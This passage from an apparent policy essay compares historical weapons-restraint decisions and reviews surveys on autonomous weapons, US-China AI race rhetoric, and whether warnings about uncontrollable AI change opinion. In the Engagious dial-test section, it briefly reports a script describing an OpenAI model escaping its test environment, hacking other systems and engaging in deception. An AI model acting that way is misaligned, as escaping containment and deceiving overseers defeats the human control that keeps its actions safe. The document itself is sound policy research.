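| | Biological weapons, 1969 | Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | Missile shield, 1985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was beyond control | Where the agents would spread | How destructive bombs could become | What untested software would do in battle |
| Who would suffer from it | Possibly the user and its allies | Mainly the enemy, in the eyes of supporters | The user, if it relied on the shield |
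| Substitute | Nuclear weapons | Atomic bombs | Nuclear retaliation |
| Expected to be decisive | No | Yes | Yes, if it worked |
| Beliefs about the rival | Able to build them, plans unknown | Able to build it, perhaps soon | Doing similar research |
| Result | Nixon gave them up | Truman went ahead | Research continued, but no weapon in space entered service |

Truman had asked whether the Soviets could build the hydrogen bomb. In 1969 they could make biological weapons, and American officials believed it. So a belief that rivals can build a weapon does not by itself defeat an argument for restraint. That belief was persuasive in 1950 because Truman's military advisers thought the hydrogen bomb might decide a war or frighten allies into submission, whereas in 1969 hardly anyone outside the Joint Chiefs thought biological weapons could do the same.

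A substitute was not enough by itself either. Oppenheimer's committee offered the atomic stockpile as one, much as Kissinger offered nuclear weapons in 1969. But Kissinger's substitute was plainly more powerful than the weapon he wanted to give up, while Oppenheimer was asking Truman to rely on the weaker bomb when the Soviets might get the stronger one. That required confidence that "enough" was as good as "more". Truman's advisers mostly lacked that confidence, though York thinks they should have had it.

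Lack of control also encourages restraint more when it threatens the user. When Kissinger asked about an epidemic spreading from one half of Europe to the other, Vannoy had no good answer. Fermi and Rabi warned that the bomb endangered all of humanity, but an official in 1950 could imagine it falling on Moscow and see no reason its size would harm Americans. Fears of worldwide fallout became a powerful political force only after the tests of the mid-1950s.

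Parnas's case suggests that timing matters too. Nixon's officials were judging a weapon that the Army had tested for years. Reagan's were paying for research, and a government can fund research into a system without trusting it. Parnas's objection would have had its full force only if somebody had proposed dismantling the missiles and relying on the shield, which never happened. He said the shield could never be trusted, but replying that it could not be trusted yet was enough to justify another year's budget.

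By these standards, superintelligence is a mixed case. If the warnings are right, it would harm its builder, as a contagious disease would, and that favours restraint. But its advocates expect it to be decisive and believe rivals are close to building it, as Truman's advisers thought about the hydrogen bomb. Neither side has an obvious substitute for it, either.

Three American decisions are too few to show how much each condition matters, and the Soviet record is a reason not to treat any of them as a law. In the 1970s the Soviet Union had a vast nuclear arsenal and needed smallpox no more than the United States needed anthrax. It was also working with agents that could have spread back and killed its own people. If the conditions that seem to explain Nixon's decision were enough, Soviet leaders would have made the same one. Instead they signed the treaty and expanded their programme.

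## Evidence on how these claims change opinion and policy

Nixon, Truman and Reagan each had several reasons for what they did, so their decisions cannot show how much a claim about lost control contributed. A randomized experiment could measure such a claim's effect on opinion. Researchers would tell one group that nobody can control a weapon or an AI system, tell a second that control is difficult but possible, and tell a third nothing, then ask all three whether they support limits. They would need to test separately the claim that no agreement could hold, because that claim probably has the opposite effect.

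Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether claims that human control of weapons or AI is impossible change people's opinions. The closest studies vary something related, such as how useful a weapon is, how often it makes mistakes, or how dangerous an arms race would be.

### Experiments on autonomous weapons

In a 2013 survey by the political scientist Charli Carpenter, about 55 per cent of the Americans surveyed opposed autonomous weapons. Campaigners for a ban use such figures as a legal argument, because the Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, refers to the "dictates of the public conscience".

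*Building social science knowledge on public attitudes and autonomous weapons* (Horowitz, 2016) describes how Michael Horowitz tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons was. He asked some respondents a neutral question and told others that the weapons would protect American troops or work better than the alternatives. On the neutral question, 48 per cent opposed the weapons, 38 per cent supported them and the rest were unsure. Support rose when the weapons seemed necessary or when rivals had them. The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems* reports Horowitz as saying that people's moral qualms went away once they heard that adversaries were already developing and deploying the technology.

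Saying that opposition "went away" is probably too strong. Carpenter (2016), in *How not to measure the public conscience*, points out that half the respondents still opposed the weapons after Horowitz had described them as necessary and effective. She also objects that he tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons. None of his respondents read about weapons that malfunctioned or turned on their operators, so the experiment did not test the claim about lost control. Horowitz replied that he strongly suspected such scenarios would increase opposition, but that he had been testing whether existing opposition would weaken, which some of it did.

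A 2018 survey by Brookings, a Washington research institute, found a similar effect. Thirty per cent of adult internet users wanted AI developed for warfare and 39 per cent did not. When the question supposed that adversaries were already developing such weapons, 45 per cent were in favour and 25 per cent against. The premise that "rivals will deploy anyway" therefore raised support by about 15 percentage points. But the survey compared answers to two questions rather than two randomly assigned groups, and respondents may have taken the second question as a hint about what a sensible person would answer.

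A later experiment comes closer to the question of control. *Algorithmic Aversion?* asked 999 Americans in June 2022 to choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one for a strike on insurgents near a village. With no information about errors, only 7 per cent chose the autonomous drone. The other groups read figures on how often each drone mistook civilians for insurgents:

| What respondents read | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone | Approximate share choosing it |
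|---|---|---|
| Nothing about errors | starting point | 7% |
| Both drones make equally many errors | 2.0 times the odds above | 13% |
| The remote-controlled drone makes slightly more | 10.2 times the odds above | 61% |
| The remote-controlled drone makes many more | 1.2 times the odds above, not a significant change | 66% |

The shares below the first row are calculated from the odds and ignore any adjustment for respondents' characteristics, such as age and education. In a separate survey, people guessed that the autonomous drone would misidentify targets about 55 per cent of the time and the remote-controlled one about 37 per cent.

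Much of the public's aversion to autonomous weapons therefore seems to come from a belief that they make more mistakes. A warning that nobody can control them would presumably strengthen that belief. But any opposition this creates might not last, because in the experiment a single sentence about error rates turned a small minority of supporters into a majority. Outside an experiment, people would also have to believe the army that supplied the figures.

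About a third of respondents still wanted a human pilot even when the pilot was a much worse choice. Horowitz and Maxey's *Morally opposed?* (2026) likewise finds that moral conviction is common among Americans but that some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to error rates. It made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. This doesn't contradict the findings about rivals, because the experiment varied who the enemy was, not whether the enemy also had autonomous weapons.

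### The race with China

The most direct test of arms-race messages is a survey experiment on 2,000 Americans in 2018, described in GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*. GovAI is a research group on the governance of AI. Everyone read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Three of the four groups then read a short news article:

- a security official wanted heavy investment to stay ahead of China;
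- Elon Musk warned that the race could raise the risk of a catastrophic war;
- Stephen Hawking gave the same warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

All four groups said how much they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI and that it should work hard to cooperate with China.

Only Musk's warning had a clear effect. According to GovAI, it reduced agreement with military investment by 27 per cent, although a percentage is an awkward way to measure a change on an agreement scale. It did not significantly increase support for cooperation. The appeal to stay ahead of China had little effect, perhaps because all the respondents had already read that a race was under way.

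This result should be replicated before anyone bases a campaign on it. Hawking's article carried the same warning of war and had no clear effect, so the messenger or the wording may have mattered more than the danger. The researchers also made six comparisons (three articles and two questions), and six independent tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold would produce at least one false positive about a quarter of the time even if no article had any effect. With some 500 people in each group, a yes-or-no question would reliably detect only differences of about nine percentage points or more, so the articles that "did little" may still have had modest effects.

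There is only weak evidence for GovAI's suggestion that Musk's warning made people see investment and cooperation as alternatives. In GovAI's *Appendix C*, the correlation between answers about the two policies is −0.12 among people who read the warning and −0.06 among those who read no article, a difference that chance could easily produce. Most Americans in the survey saw little conflict between the two policies.

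Every group in the experiment read that a race was beginning, so the experiment cannot show the effect of that statement alone. Polls have asked people to choose between rules for AI and the lead over China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters preferred stricter rules for AI even if that might cede the lead. In a March 2025 poll, 2,299 voters gave a similar answer when asked about making American companies less competitive. Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a poll with similar results, which a coalition of creative organisations commissioned as part of its campaign for responsible AI use.

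Other surveys find that Americans do care about the race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concludes that the public broadly shares the White House's view of a competition for dominance. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 43 per cent of respondents called American leadership in AI extremely or very important, and 22 per cent called it not too important or not at all important. Among Republicans, 54 per cent said it was important, compared with 34 per cent of Democrats. By three to one, those with an opinion thought China was more advanced than the United States.

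These polls conflict less than their headlines suggest, because people can want their country to lead and still put safety rules first when a pollster makes them choose. But in the April poll, people were choosing between rules and *potentially* losing the lead. A politician arguing for speed would say that the loss was certain and permanent, and people might answer differently if the choice were described that way.

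### Fear of AI and support for military AI

Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *Beyond Killer Robots*, predicted before collecting their data that people who fear AI would want less of it in the armed forces. In January 2026 they surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. They also said how strongly they associated AI with dangers such as loss of control over people's lives and a threat to humanity's existence.

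Contrary to the prediction, each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived risk went with 0.10 of a point more support for military AI. The effect was small, about 0.6 of a point from one end of the scale to the other, and seeing benefits in AI mattered over four times as much. The pattern also held for the system that kills without human intervention, which was the least popular use in every country.

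Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some respondents reason as governments do in an arms race, concluding that if AI is powerful and dangerous and others are building it, their own army should have it too. If so, a warning about AI's dangers could increase support for the weapons it was meant to discourage. The researchers also suggest that some people see AI as important in both good and bad ways. Another possible explanation is that some people agree with any statement in a survey. That habit would also explain why respondents with more confidence in international rules supported military AI more, which was again contrary to the prediction. One survey is not enough to distinguish these explanations.

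The same fear seems to increase support for regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of seven countries, found that people who considered AI a high risk were more likely to agree that it requires regulation. The two findings are compatible because people usually think of companies when asked about regulation and of enemies when asked about the military. A government could therefore satisfy a frightened public by both passing a safety law for chatbots and ordering more autonomous drones.

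### Whether warnings build support for limits

Advocates of restraint can point to large majorities. Roussel and colleagues cite polling by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 per cent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable, and they say a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated this. About 60 per cent had supported the institute's call for a six-month pause in 2023. These polls came after prominent scientists and executives had warned of catastrophe, so the warnings may have raised support, but the timing alone does not show that they did.

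Polls showing support for "safe and controllable" AI don't establish that warnings caused it. People may support it for the reason they support safe bridges, without having heard any warning. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) finds little strong evidence that the best-known warnings increased public interest in regulating AI, and argues that people avoid messages that remind them of death. It recommends talking about more immediate harms.

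The research firm Engagious tried to combine the two approaches in the summer of 2026. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of tests with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each passage. In July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The August script replaced the executives' warnings with an actual event, in which an OpenAI model escaped from its closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants had never heard of the event, and many were horrified. Future dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible.

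An event of this kind is evidence that control failed, which is a much weaker claim than that it must fail, but apparently a more persuasive one. However, Engagious changed other parts of the script between rounds, including an admission that the subject sounded like science fiction, and focus groups are too small to yield reliable percentages. First-round participants had also backed all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so there is clearer evidence that the story changed what people feared than that it changed what they supported.

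Some conservative men worried that if the United States regulated itself, nothing would bind China. Most of them wanted a binding international agreement and did not conclude that regulation was pointless. Their response bears on the claim that no agreement would hold.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and sorted them into two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. The camps disagreed about how important safety work is. But 78 per cent of all the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and they must include many who see AI as a controllable tool.

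Research on climate change offers an analogy. In a study published in 2024, Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tested eleven short messages and exercises on about 59,000 people in 63 countries. The message designed to provoke negative emotions increased information sharing the most, raising the proportion of people who shared by about 12 per cent. It also reduced the effort people put into a tedious task that paid for planting real trees. If warnings about AI work in the same way, they will spread quickly but produce less action than their popularity suggests. The comparison is loose because the message described terrible consequences without claiming that nobody could prevent them, and because no country can gain a decisive advantage over its rivals by emitting more carbon.

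### How talk of a race could start one

In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton described a sound bank that collapses because its depositors believe it is about to. He called this a self-fulfilling prophecy. An arms race could begin in the same way:

1. Officials or companies in one country announce that a rival is racing and that nothing will stop it.
2. Their government spends more, loosens safety rules and tries to slow the rival down.
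3. The rival's government sees these measures, takes them as hostile and speeds up its own work.
4. The first government cites this as proof that it was right.

The belief also goes untested, because officials who are sure that a rival would reject an agreement never propose one.

The prophecy can fulfil itself only in a trust game, because in a prisoner's dilemma both governments would race anyway.

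In 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, argued that the rhetoric of an AI race was dangerous even if no race existed, because it encouraged developers to cut corners on safety and made cooperation harder. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence that China was racing to build superintelligence, and that American policy based on the belief in such a race could start one. Both arguments rest on the public record, and neither work measured how much the rhetoric changed anyone's decisions.

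A 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors examined who had spread the story of a US-China AI race. Its title calls technology companies and their allies "power brokers" in that race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives a similar history. It reports that three ideas became popular in American policy circles after the release of ChatGPT: that human-level AI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would dominate permanently. It says these ideas, combined with existing rivalry with China, produced a strategy of holding China back by restricting its access to chips. Shakeel Hashim, one of the paper's authors, edits Transformer, so the two accounts should count as one source.

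Companies do stand to gain from the story. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote in August 2026 of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. Both effects would help Meta. But a claim that benefits a company can still be true, so this is a reason to check what the companies say about China rather than dismiss it.

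Determining whether talk created a race or the race was coming anyway would take several kinds of evidence. The simplest is the order of events, which fits poorly with the strongest version of the claim that talk created the race. The United States imposed its first sweeping controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The fear of a sudden leap to superintelligence that spread through Washington after that release cannot have caused the controls, though it may explain why later governments kept and tightened them.

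Records of what the rival's leaders said in private would be better evidence. The prophecy was self-fulfilling if Chinese officials approved a programme because of American speeches or chip controls, but not if they had already approved it for their own reasons. Outsiders rarely see such records until decades later. In 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, but the announcement cannot show whether he would have done so without American competition.

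A third test is whether correcting a false claim changes policy. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had only 10 to 25 launchers for intercontinental missiles. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Either the false belief had built up momentum that the correction could not stop, or the government had wanted the missiles for other reasons. The effect of any correction about China and AI will probably be just as hard to interpret.

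China's behavior poses a difficulty for the view that talk of an AI race strongly affects policy. American officials and executives have talked of such a race for years, yet Rendall and colleagues, who share Ó hÉigeartaigh's concern, judge that China still does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. At most, then, the rhetoric has so far helped to push one country into racing. Its effect may be slow, the shortage of chips may have left China unable to respond, or the rhetoric may have less influence than its critics fear.

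### From opinion to decisions

Most survey respondents have never thought about the subject. Horowitz notes that citizens pay little attention to foreign policy and that governments and campaigners, who know more, shape public opinion. A poll taken after several years of rhetoric about an arms race may therefore reflect what officials have been saying as much as it limits what they can do.

Officials may also react differently from the public. In Schwartz and Horowitz's survey experiment on nuclear threats, the British public thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but MPs did not. An experiment on voters could therefore find a large effect that would be absent among the few people who decide. Some decisions never reach voters. For example, Truman's scientific advisers made their case against the hydrogen bomb in a secret report.

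Governments have not followed public opinion closely on autonomous weapons either. *Algorithmic Aversion?* reports that about 61 per cent of respondents in international Ipsos polls opposed these weapons, yet the United States and Russia still resisted a treaty in Geneva. In the nine-country survey, differences between countries accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation in support for military AI, and the rest was among people in the same country. If publics elsewhere are as similar to one another, their opinions can explain little of why some 130 governments want a binding treaty and a dozen do not.
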